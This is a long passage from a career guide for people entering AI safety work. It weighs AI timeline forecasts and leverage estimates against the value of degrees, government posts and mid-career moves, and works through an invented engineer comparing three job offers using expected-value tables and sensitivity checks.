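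2. Finding efficiency improvements takes labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × compute). With the same compute, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.
3. The easiest improvements go first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour each month. Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten.

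Anthropic staff informally report a roughly 12-fold boost from AI, which fits, although people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If the boost keeps compounding, Cotra's simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The second step is the weak point, because with ten times the labour and the same number of chips, experiments might become the main constraint and slow the loop, as Erdil expects.

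Few people expected the acceleration to be substantial. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team did not, and that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Patel adds that Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. But nobody knows whether the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the first quarter.

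A single surprising measurement at one company should change a person's forecast, but not so much that they expect transformative AI by 2027. Suppose someone raised the chance of transformative AI within six years from 25% to 40% after reading METR's assessment. A six-year plan would then keep 60% of its value instead of 75%, a loss of one fifth. If the plan had been three times as good as the alternative, it would still be better.

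### Forecasts go out of date quickly

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more (Clark 2026, *Import AI 455*). He meant a system that could plausibly build its own successor. People still quote the figure, but it predates METR's assessment and most of the year's mathematical results, so it is better to treat it as one well-informed person's view from that spring.

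Forecasts have also moved in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Someone who enrolled on a doctorate after the first change and left after the second would have delayed starting work by a year without earning the degree. Researchers surveyed about AI progress have mostly expected it to be slower than it was. In 2022, respondents expected AI to write simple Python code in 2027, but it could do so in 2023.

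The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest version of its model extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median guesses in August were that AI made coding 2 times as fast, that the speedup minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder requires a 20-fold speedup. The speedup minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. If it doubled every 3.6 months, as staff surveys at Anthropic suggest after a correction, the date would be late 2027.

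Even this careful method depends on guesses about how much AI speeds up programmers, which researchers have found hard to measure. One of the three forecasters thought the full model was too confident and lowered its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. This ten-point gap between the model and its builder gives career planners a rough idea of how precise such forecasts can be.

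### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

Leverage is the expected effect of a person's work if transformative AI arrives at a given time. It can differ between scenarios that are equally likely. Many people assume that leverage is highest if transformative AI arrives soon, because fewer people would be prepared and the risk of AI takeover would be greater. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) tests that assumption.

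The note compares three dates by which AI companies might fully automate AI research. If this happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very probably be responsible, governments will hardly have adapted, and progress afterwards is likely to be very fast. If it happened by 2035, society would have had a decade to get used to AI, other companies might be ahead, and China might lead. If it happened by 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead, and the safety community would have had nearly 20 more years to learn and build resources.

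For work that aims to prevent an AI takeover, Forethought defines the impact as:

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

People who think about timelines usually consider only the first factor. To estimate the second, the note's two authors separately guessed the chances of avoiding other disasters, such as a tiny group seizing power, a pandemic, or people fixing bad values in place for good. Multiplying the guesses gives the chance of a nearly ideal future, provided that AI does not take over:

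| AI research fully automated by the end of | First author | Second author |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 scenario on the first author's figures (0.27/0.21), and 1.54 times as much on the second's (0.068/0.044). A researcher would therefore have to cut takeover risk by 1.29 to 1.54 percentage points in the 2027 scenario to have the same leverage as cutting it by one point in the 2035 scenario.

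Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers could plausibly focus on the scenario in which transformative AI arrives early. They can start immediately, and if time is short, the field will lack people more than money because nobody can train enough newcomers before the critical period. Forethought points funders towards dates closer to 2035. It would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by the end of 2027, but by 2035 funders could have built up new organisations. If AI progress is slower by then, they might also be able to pay for large amounts of work by human-level AI systems that people can still control.

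For people who want to make the future better in other ways, such as by preventing a coup, Forethought tentatively suggests planning for 2045. Their work only improves the future if humanity avoids an AI takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely if transformative AI arrives later.

The person also has to multiply their leverage in each scenario by how likely that scenario is. Suppose an experienced researcher could cut the risk by 2 points in 2027 and 1 point in 2035. Their leverage is 30–55% higher in the early scenario. If they think 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, they should still plan mainly for 2035.

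Newcomers are in a worse position than when the note came out, because the end of 2027 was almost two years away then and is 13 months away now. Someone who needs a year of training would finish just before the early scenario happens. Newcomers who don't already have a skill that an employer can use would have little influence in that scenario and should plan for later ones.

The authors call the work a rough research note and describe several of their inputs as "illegible guesses". They admit that on a different day they could have ranked the early scenario highest. They consider it most important that the value of the future be included in the calculation at all. The gap between their estimates supports their caution about the numbers. The second author's estimate for 2027 is about a fifth of the first's, mainly because the first gave a 57% chance that good enough values would prevail and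 the second gave 16%. The note also contains a small arithmetic error, since the first author's inputs for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14.

The scores for 2045 are low largely because both authors assume that extreme concentration of power is about 50% likely if China dominates, and much less likely if the United States does. A reader who doubts this would rate the later scenarios higher. But the assumption matters less for the advice to experienced workers, which is based mainly on their being able to start now.

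### Ord's five-year projects and Wildeford's sudden openings

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years for when transformative AI will arrive, and that most of those experts are unsure themselves. At the time, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance to dates after 2050.

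Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years from now. He thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that it will arrive within five years. He estimates that a book takes five years to have much effect, including the time needed to find a publisher and for readers to act on it. A book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if there were no risk of AI arriving first. Ord says he used to overestimate how much this risk counted against writing another book.

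Ord acknowledges that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the chance of being too late. If the field grows 20% a year, a five-year project would keep only 32% of its value (0.8 × 0.40). Ord guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI timelines took five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best option about half the time after considering them. His reason is that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

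Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, gave very different advice in 2026. He thinks AI systems will likely be able to fully automate AI research in around four years, with about a 10% chance within one year. He expects most of a person's impact to come from a few sudden, unpredictable openings. He compares these to March 2020, when COVID made years of pandemic planning matter within weeks, and some of the most useful people had no special preparation but were in the right place and reacted fast. On these assumptions, he thinks six years of study before doing anything useful "seems insane". He instead recommends preparing broadly, staying close to where such openings are likely to appear, and rethinking the plan every few months.

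Wildeford and Ord disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. Wildeford's dates are for automating AI research, while Ord's are for AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, which might come some years later. Even so, Wildeford's 10% chance within a year is well above Ord's forecast, in which the chance takes about three years to reach 10%. If Wildeford's view meant a 60% chance that a five-year project would finish too late, the project would keep 40% of its value, so it would need a payoff 2.5 times that of immediate work to be equally worthwhile. On Ord's figures, it would need only 1.25 times the payoff. Both would therefore favor a five-year project with five times the payoff of immediate work, unless the field grew quickly.

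Wildeford and Ord both draw on examples that turned out well. Wildeford suggests studying people who became leading experts on a narrow policy question within 12 months. He says he has seen many of them. People who tried and failed are harder to find, so this method will make a fast rise look easier than it is. Ord describes Giving What We Can, a donor community he helped found, which has grown to more than 10,000 members over 17 years. He also mentions *The Precipice*, his successful book on existential risk. Most new organisations and books are much less successful.

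The events of 2026 support Wildeford's point that taking advantage of a sudden opening often requires position and trust built through slower work. The AI Security Institute's directors could write to the Prime Minister in November because they already ran the institute, and Coxon's resignation drew so much attention partly because he had worked at two leading companies. Both opportunities were sudden, but neither was open to someone who had started preparing that month. The two kinds of advice are therefore easier to combine than they first seem.

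In 2023, a researcher at Redwood Research decided to act as if he had four years before AI forced him to change what he was doing, then three more before it transformed the world. He deliberately made the first figure shorter than his median estimate. He planned to spend about 70% of his effort on work that could produce results within those four years and 20% on learning things with no immediate use. A month was about 2% of the four years, so wasting one would matter, but he still had time to study.

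### A student's calculation

A first-year university student tried to settle the same question with numbers. The student compared a "sprint" into technical safety research with staying at university to build up skills and perhaps recruit others. They thought transformative AI was equally likely to come on a short or a medium timeline, and guessed the impact of each plan:

| Plan | Short timeline | Medium timeline | Average if equally likely |
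| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sprint | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Stay and invest | 0 | 50 | 25 |

Investing wins by a factor of seven. The student then asked how confident in short timelines they would have to be to prefer the sprint. If p is the probability of a short timeline, the plans are equally good when:

5p + 2(1 − p) = 50(1 − p)

This gives p = 48/53, or 91%. The student found that reassuring, because hardly anyone should be 91% sure of something so uncertain.

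But the result depends almost entirely on the 50, which is a guess about how useful a first-year student will become. If the payoff from investing is L, the break-even probability is (L − 2)/(L + 3):

| Assumed payoff from investing on a medium timeline | Chance of a short timeline at which the sprint becomes better |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 91% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 5 | 38% |

Cutting the payoff from 50 to 10 lowers the break-even point to 62%. Many well-informed people put the chance of a short timeline above that, and Kokotajlo might be one of them. Even odds would still favor investing with a payoff of 10, but only modestly, by 5 to 3.5.

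The payoff of 50 assumes that investing makes the student 25 times as useful on a medium timeline as the sprint does. A contributor to 80,000 Hours' AI guide has suggested that building career capital, an organisation or a movement can multiply someone's leverage by about ten, which would make the payoff 20 and the break-even point 78%. The field will also have grown by the time the student graduates and gains experience. If it triples, a payoff of 50 falls to about 17 and the break-even point to 75%.

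The figure of 2 for the sprint on a medium timeline may also be too low. The student assumed that sprinting would leave them worn out and without deep foundations. But someone who gets a research job at 20 can learn from good colleagues, and might know more by 25 than a classmate who stayed in lectures. Suppose the sprint is worth 5 on either timeline and investing is worth 10 on a medium one. The break-even point is then 50%, so the student could reasonably choose either.

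The calculation is most useful for showing which guess the decision depends on. For this student, it is the size of the later benefit. They could learn about that by talking to people five years ahead of them, which would probably change the answer more than another hour of reading forecasts.

### A doctorate

Someone who starts a six-year American PhD in autumn 2027 will finish in 2033. The chance that transformative AI has not arrived by then is less than 30% on the early forecast and close to 90% on the late one. On the early forecast, a plan that produces nothing until the degree is complete is worth choosing only if its benefits would be very large.

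Most doctorates produce something of value before graduation. An organiser at the campaign group PauseAI has complained that people seeking career advice tell her a PhD is obviously ruled out, as if students could have no impact until they graduate. She pointed out that students have authority, some income and a flexible timetable, and that she had organised other students while at Harvard. If a third of a doctorate's value comes from research published in the second year, and there is a 60% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by then, the doctorate keeps 40% of its value on the early forecast instead of 30%.

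The type of doctorate therefore matters at least as much as the forecast. A doctorate is much easier to defend if the supervisor already works on AI safety, the student can publish on it in the first two years, and the student can leave with a master's degree if a good job appears. Spending four years on an unrelated topic just for the title relies on transformative AI arriving late.

### A junior government post

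A junior post can be useful at two very different times. In the first couple of years, the person might be in the right office when a minister or legislator suddenly needs someone who understands the subject. Much later, they might be making the decisions themselves. The first possibility keeps most of its value even if the early forecast is right, provided they can start work soon. A long wait for security clearance could use up much of the time available.

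Taking a post in order to reach a senior one makes more sense if transformative AI arrives later. If the promotion takes ten years, it comes at the end of 2036. Ord's median is 2038, so he would give the promotion a better than even chance of coming in time. On Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, the chance is below 30%. People who take the post only for the role they might have in 2036 should therefore have a forecast closer to Ord's than to Kokotajlo's. Anyone who would be glad to have done the first two years even without the promotion doesn't need to choose between the two forecasts.

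American political jobs also depend on elections. Ord used Kokotajlo's forecast to calculate a 28% chance that AI would match the top experts during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and a 35% chance that it would do so during the next. On that forecast, one of the shortest timelines then available, a person who can only get an appointment if the other party wins in 2028 would have had a 72% chance of the job coming before AI reached that level. Kokotajlo now expects this sooner, so the figure is probably lower. They could spend the intervening two years working in Congress or a state government, where they might have some influence before the election.

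### A mid-career move

A lawyer, engineer or manager with 15 years' experience can usually switch faster, because they already have the skill and mainly need to learn the subject and meet the people who hire. If that takes a year, they keep about two thirds of the benefit on the early forecast and more than four fifths on the late one, even after allowing for growth in the field.

Waiting another year reduces impact by the same proportion again. For a manager expecting a promotion next year, staying for it is worthwhile only if the promotion will raise their later impact by about 50% on the early forecast, or about 20% on the late one. A promotion from deputy to head of operations might do that at an employer that struggles to hire experienced managers, but one more year in the same job almost certainly won't.

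Forethought's advice that experienced people should plan for early scenarios is about people who know the field well enough to do useful work immediately, so it doesn't automatically apply to people whose experience is in another field. A security engineer who could defend a model from the first week probably qualifies, but a corporate lawyer who has never read an AI bill doesn't yet. The lawyer could find out how far off they are by spending three months of evenings on a narrow question, such as who is liable when an AI agent breaks into a computer, and sending the result to people who work on it. If those people start asking for more, the lawyer won't need long to become useful. If nobody replies, the lawyer still has a salary and can compare the move with other offers.

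## Comparing offers for one person

An adviser's ranking of roles is only a starting point for someone choosing between acceptable offers. Much also depends on how well that person would do each job and on who would do it if they declined.

Personal fit (how someone would compare with others in the role) includes what they could learn as well as what they can already do, according to 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*. Someone who fits a role well may still add little by accepting it. For example, an engineer who is twice as productive as a typical one might be only slightly better than the person the company would hire instead.

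Comparative advantage takes other people's options into account too. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* defines it as the job in which a person has the most impact once people can coordinate. In its main example, Carlie and Dave can each do research or outreach, with these effects:

| | Research | Outreach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
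| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If each role has room for only one person, Carlie and Dave achieve the most when Carlie does outreach and Dave does research (7 + 1 = 8, against 2 + 4 = 6). Dave is worse at research than Carlie, and worse at research than at outreach, but he gives up only 3 by doing research, while Carlie would give up 5.

That arrangement works only if Carlie and Dave respond to each other's choices. If Dave does outreach regardless, Carlie should do research. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* warns that the theory of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps them. This is probably true of offers from large employers, because an applicant rarely knows who the other candidates are or what else they could do. The idea is more useful among people who know one another. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Todd and someone called Matt both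 considered running it. They decided that Todd would run it better and Matt could earn more elsewhere, so Todd should run it and Matt should donate.

### How much workers differ

In some kinds of work, a few people produce most of the output. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) examined the performance of 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. A power law, in which extreme results are fairly common, fitted the data much better than a bell curve. *How much do people differ in productivity?* (80,000 Hours, 2021) reports that about 1% of founders in the start-up programme Y Combinator held 80% of the equity. But in many regular jobs, the top 10% of workers produce only about a quarter of the output.

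Some of this inequality comes from who researchers study and what they count. Marritt's *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think* describes a 2014 critique by Beck, Beatty and Sackett. Published scientists and professional athletes already come from the top of the ability range, and the top end of a bell curve looks highly skewed by itself. Counts such as publications can also exaggerate differences in ability, because some people have more time or better opportunities.

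Luck also makes results unequal, and someone choosing a job should care only about differences they can predict. A lottery has extremely unequal results, but nobody could have predicted the winners. 80,000 Hours thinks predictable differences are still large in research, where scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later publications. This may be because small advantages multiply. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all go right. Someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 35% of these projects, while someone who gets each right 95% of the time will complete 60%.

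### What interviews and early success predict

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports how well common hiring tests predict job performance. A correlation of 0 means a test doesn't help predict performance, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that the higher scorer of two candidates would also do the job better, assuming scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

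| Test | Correlation with performance | Chance that the higher scorer does better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52% |

Combining several tests helps a little. Across all combinations of five common tests, the average correlation was 0.47. Results vary a lot between workplaces, and the correlation for structured interviews is probably below 0.18 in about one in ten of them.

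These correlations give a rough idea of how much better a successful candidate will be than the runner-up. Suppose the top 10% of workers produce a quarter of the output, and one candidate scores a standard deviation higher than the other in a structured interview. If output follows a log-normal curve, a common skewed shape, the employer can expect about 30% more output from the higher scorer. If the top 10% produce half of the output, which is closer to the pattern in research, the employer can expect about 70% more. Many runners-up score within a standard deviation of the successful candidate, so the usual gap is smaller.

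Early success is also an imperfect guide. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data on 34,839 of the world's best athletes, scientists, musicians and chess players. In sport and chess, the top young performers and the top adults were nearly 90% different people. For example, 82% of athletes who competed internationally as juniors never did so as seniors. But the other 18% is a much higher success rate than an ordinary junior could expect, and the review found that early performance predicts later performance among people below the elite.

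Güllich and colleagues found that, among the very best adults, those who went furthest had tended to do worse when young. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* uses simulations and data from chess and athletics to show that selection alone can produce such a pattern. If people can reach the top through either early talent or later improvement, those who got there with less early talent must have improved more, so the pattern doesn't show that a slow start helps. Brooke Macnamara, who co-wrote the review with Güllich, told Purdue University that many early top performers continue to do well. A strong early record is therefore a good sign, but lacking one isn't a reason for people to rule themselves out.

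### An engineer with three offers

Consider Nadia, an invented engineer who has spent eight years building fraud-detection systems at a British bank. She has offers from a government AI institute, from an AI company's monitoring team and from a small non-profit that evaluates models. She can compare them like this:

net value = timing factor × (output beyond the next candidate × chance someone uses it × effect if used) − harm

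The timing factor comes from the rule in the previous section. Output beyond the next candidate is a fraction of a typical worker's output, so 0.5 means Nadia would produce more than the runner-up by half of what a typical worker produces. The effect is what a typical worker's output for a year would achieve if someone acted on all of it, and Nadia sets it at 10 for all three jobs. Harm uses the same units as the effect.

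| Offer | Timing factor | Output beyond the next candidate | Chance someone uses it | Effect if used | Harm | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Company | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 10 | 0.3 | 1.03 |
| Non-profit | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The company would use her work soonest and most often, but it has the strongest applicants, so she would add less there than in the other two jobs. Her work might also help it train stronger models faster. Few engineers with her experience accept government pay, so she would be harder to replace at the institute, but her reports would have to persuade officials. The non-profit is equally short of people like her and has even less power to make anyone act.

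All these inputs are guesses. Zero is probably too low an estimate of the government job's harm, since a flawed test could reassure ministers about a dangerous model.

### Which inputs decide the order

Nadia can change one guess at a time and see whether the order changes.

| Change | Government | Company | Non-profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.2 | 1.03 | 0.85 |
| She would add 0.3 at the company, not 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
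| Officials use 20% of her work, not 30% | 0.8 | 1.03 | 0.85 |
| The company job does twice as much harm | 1.2 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Others use 30% of the non-profit's work, not 20% | 1.2 | 1.03 | 1.3 |
| Every effect and every harm doubles | 2.4 | 2.06 | 1.7 |

Each offer comes first in at least one row. The last row shows the effect of a more severe risk, which leaves the order unchanged for the reason given in the earlier section on the size of the risk. Nadia would therefore learn more from asking the company about its second choice than from reading another estimate of the chance of extinction. An answer that raised her estimate from 0.2 to just 0.23 would put the company ahead.

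The decimal places make the government job's lead look more certain than it is. If each of the three inputs in the brackets has a 90% chance of being within a factor of two of the truth, and the errors are independent, the government job has only about a 56% chance of being better than the company job. If the inputs share an error, perhaps because Nadia got them all from one enthusiastic recruiter, checking them against each other won't reveal it.

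A single figure for expected harm also combines the harm's probability and size. The company's 0.3 could mean a certain loss of 0.3 or a 3% chance of a loss of 10. Someone especially unwilling to risk doing serious harm might accept the job in the first case and refuse it in the second.

The calculation is still useful for finding where Nadia and someone else disagree. If a friend thinks she should take the company job, they can compare their inputs and may find that they differ only on how often officials read test reports. They couldn't learn that from an overall score. Nadia should not treat a difference of 0.17 as a reason to take a job she would dislike.

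### A student and a senior official

A second-year student usually has no offers like Nadia's, and little evidence about their own fit. *Your goal isn't really to get a job* advises people early in their careers to build rare, valuable skills and make them visible to others before pursuing a job at an effective altruist organisation. That is sensible for most students, provided the skill is also useful outside this field. Changing direction is easiest at this age, so the student could spend one term on a small machine learning project and another writing about an AI bill, and notice which they improve at faster. 80,000 Hours thinks how fast someone improves, compared with others who have similar experience, probably predicts long-term success better than their current performance.

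A senior official with no technical training knows which minister will block a proposal and which department will have to pay for it. An AI company would find it hard to teach an engineer these things. Moving to a company's policy team would use some of this knowledge, but the official would give up the authority of their post. They might do more good by staying in government, learning the basics of AI and hiring a technical adviser.

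Basic technical knowledge can matter a lot in policymaking. *Techies Wanted*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays an anecdote about an influential policymaker who did not know that modifying a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. After learning this, the policymaker apparently came to favour restricting the release of some models. An official can learn such facts in weeks, but an engineer would need years to reach a position to act on them.

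The essay's main argument applies more to Nadia. It claims that many technical people underestimate their fit for policy work because they don't think of themselves as political, and that most policy roles don't require unusually good social skills. If Nadia is rejecting the government offer only because she isn't "a politics person", she should ask the institute how much politics the job involves.

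### One person's choice and a good spread of people

Suppose 98 engineers have the same three offers as Nadia, and each person who takes a job lowers the value of the next place in that role by 0.01. If all 98 choose government, which ranks first in her table, the last one adds only 0.23. They do the most good if 50 join government, 33 join companies and 15 join non-profits, because one more person would then add 0.7 in any of the three. This split does about a quarter more good in total than if everyone joined government. The 15 people who join non-profits are not making a mistake, even though that role came last in Nadia's table.

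An adviser with millions of readers therefore has to consider what happens if thousands of them follow the same ranking. Nadia changes the value of each role by only 0.01, so she can take the offer that is best given where people already work and has no duty to balance the field herself. But she should use current information, because many people may have already followed a two-year-old ranking into its top role.

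A good spread also limits the damage if a popular theory is wrong. If every worried engineer joined a company and safety research there turned out to be useless, the field would have achieved nothing. One person can't hold three full-time jobs, so their choice is always a concentrated bet. Someone who cares only about the expected good shouldn't take an otherwise worse offer to make the field more varied, unless the variety makes that job more valuable.

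Roles can also make each other more useful. A government tester's report has little effect unless an official understands it, and the official needs a tester to write it. How much Nadia adds also depends on where the runner-up would work instead, so 80,000 Hours recommends asking hiring managers what their other candidates would do if they weren't hired.

### Tests before accepting

80,000 Hours suggests a series of tests that starts with the cheapest:

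1. Read about the work for two to five hours.
2. Talk to someone who does it for about two hours, then to a friend who can give an outside view.
3. Spend about 20 hours talking to three more people in the field and reading a book or two.
4. Do a relevant project for one to four weeks.
5. Only then commit to a placement, internship or degree lasting two to 24 months.

At each step, the person asks whether their first choice has changed. When it stops changing, or when they have used up the time they set aside, they should choose, even if they still feel unsure.

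Nadia can estimate what a test is worth. Suppose she thinks the true figure for the company, which she put at 0.2, is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Without more information, she would take the government job, worth 1.2. If the hiring manager told her the true figure, she would switch to the company whenever it was 0.3, and the average value of her choice would rise to 1.37, a gain of 14%. Delaying a three-year job by four weeks loses less than 3% of its value. Four weeks of enquiry would therefore be worthwhile if the employers keep the offers open and someone answers her honestly.

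People who have left a team are among the best people to ask about it, because they no longer need their manager's approval. They can say how many hours people really worked and what became of the last project. But people who leave are often less satisfied than those who stay, so Nadia should talk to some of each. To judge whether she would do well in the job, she could average the predictions of at least five people who know the field, as 80,000 Hours recommends.

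A project should resemble the job as closely as possible. For the company offer, Nadia could spend a week building a small monitor for an open model and ask an engineer on the team to criticise it. For the government offer, she could write two pages explaining a published test result to a minister and ask an official whether they would have read it to the end. Some employers will also agree to a paid trial of a few weeks.

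Fellowships test fit more thoroughly, but they suit people without offers better. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists dozens. MATS lasts 12 weeks and pays $1,250 a week, while LASR Labs in London pays £15,000 for 13 weeks. Others are for senior security professionals or for technical people moving into policy. Most of the research fellowships that start this winter have already closed, and the next LASR Labs cohort runs from June to September 2027. According to a guide that Larkin cites, part-time remote programmes accept nearly 20% of applicants, a much larger share than the selective full-time ones accept, so they may be a better first test for someone who can't leave their job.

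### Money, family, health and a review date

Some limits should rule out an offer before it is scored. If Nadia supports a parent and the non-profit's salary would not cover the cost, she can't realistically take that job, however high it would score. The same is true of a job in San Francisco if her partner can't get a visa.

*Comparative advantage in the talent market* notes that low pay puts some people off jobs they would be good at. People without dependants who don't mind living frugally can more easily take these jobs, which gives them a reason to consider them. This shouldn't make a parent of three feel guilty about turning one down.

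Health affects how much good a person does in a job as well as how pleasant the job is. The net values are for one year of work, so the total depends on how long Nadia could stay. The government job would be worth 4.8 in total if she could do it for four years, while the company job would be worth about 1.5 if night-time alerts wore her out after 18 months. Someone who needs regular sleep to manage a health condition should ask about the on-call rota before research priorities.

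Besides the exit conditions that anyone joining a company should write down, Nadia should set a date to review her choice, perhaps a year after she starts. Before starting, she can record the guesses that decided it and how she will check them. For example, she expected officials to use 30% of her work. If she produces ten reports in the first year and officials use only one, she should ask why before resigning, because even if her estimate was right, there was a 15% chance that they would use one or none. Two such years would be much stronger evidence that her estimate was too high.

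A review can also cover the terms of a job. In a comment on *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith wrote that he would keep reconsidering whether to hold Anthropic shares, and might give them up if his influence or the wider situation changed. Being open about personal interests such as money also helps, because people who leave them out of their reasoning often raise the score of the job they wanted without admitting it.

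### Common errors

A well-known employer impresses friends and helps with later applications, so Nadia may be tempted to choose by prestige instead of comparing the offers this way. 80,000 Hours routinely sees people pursue jobs for their status while ruling out whole areas, such as government, without being able to explain what people there do. Nadia can check whether prestige is swaying her by asking if she would still rank the offer first if nobody could find out where she worked.

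Copying a famous researcher's path is risky because we rarely hear from the people who tried it and failed, which makes the odds of success hard to judge. The path may also no longer be open, since fellowships have become much harder to get into. Finding out what happened to each of ten people who started out together would be more informative than reading one successful person's memoir.

According to *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, people also commonly make the mistake of comparing themselves with different groups for different jobs. Nadia might compare her programming with her best colleagues' and her writing with the general public's, and conclude that she should go into policy. In both cases, she should compare herself with the people who would otherwise take the job.

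A good record in one workplace may not carry over fully to another. According to 80,000 Hours, one study found that star investment analysts tended to fall in the industry rankings after another firm hired them away, which suggests that part of their success came from their old team. Nadia's record at the bank may be partly due to clean data and a good manager. Before assuming that she would be far better than the next candidate, she should find out whether the new job has either.
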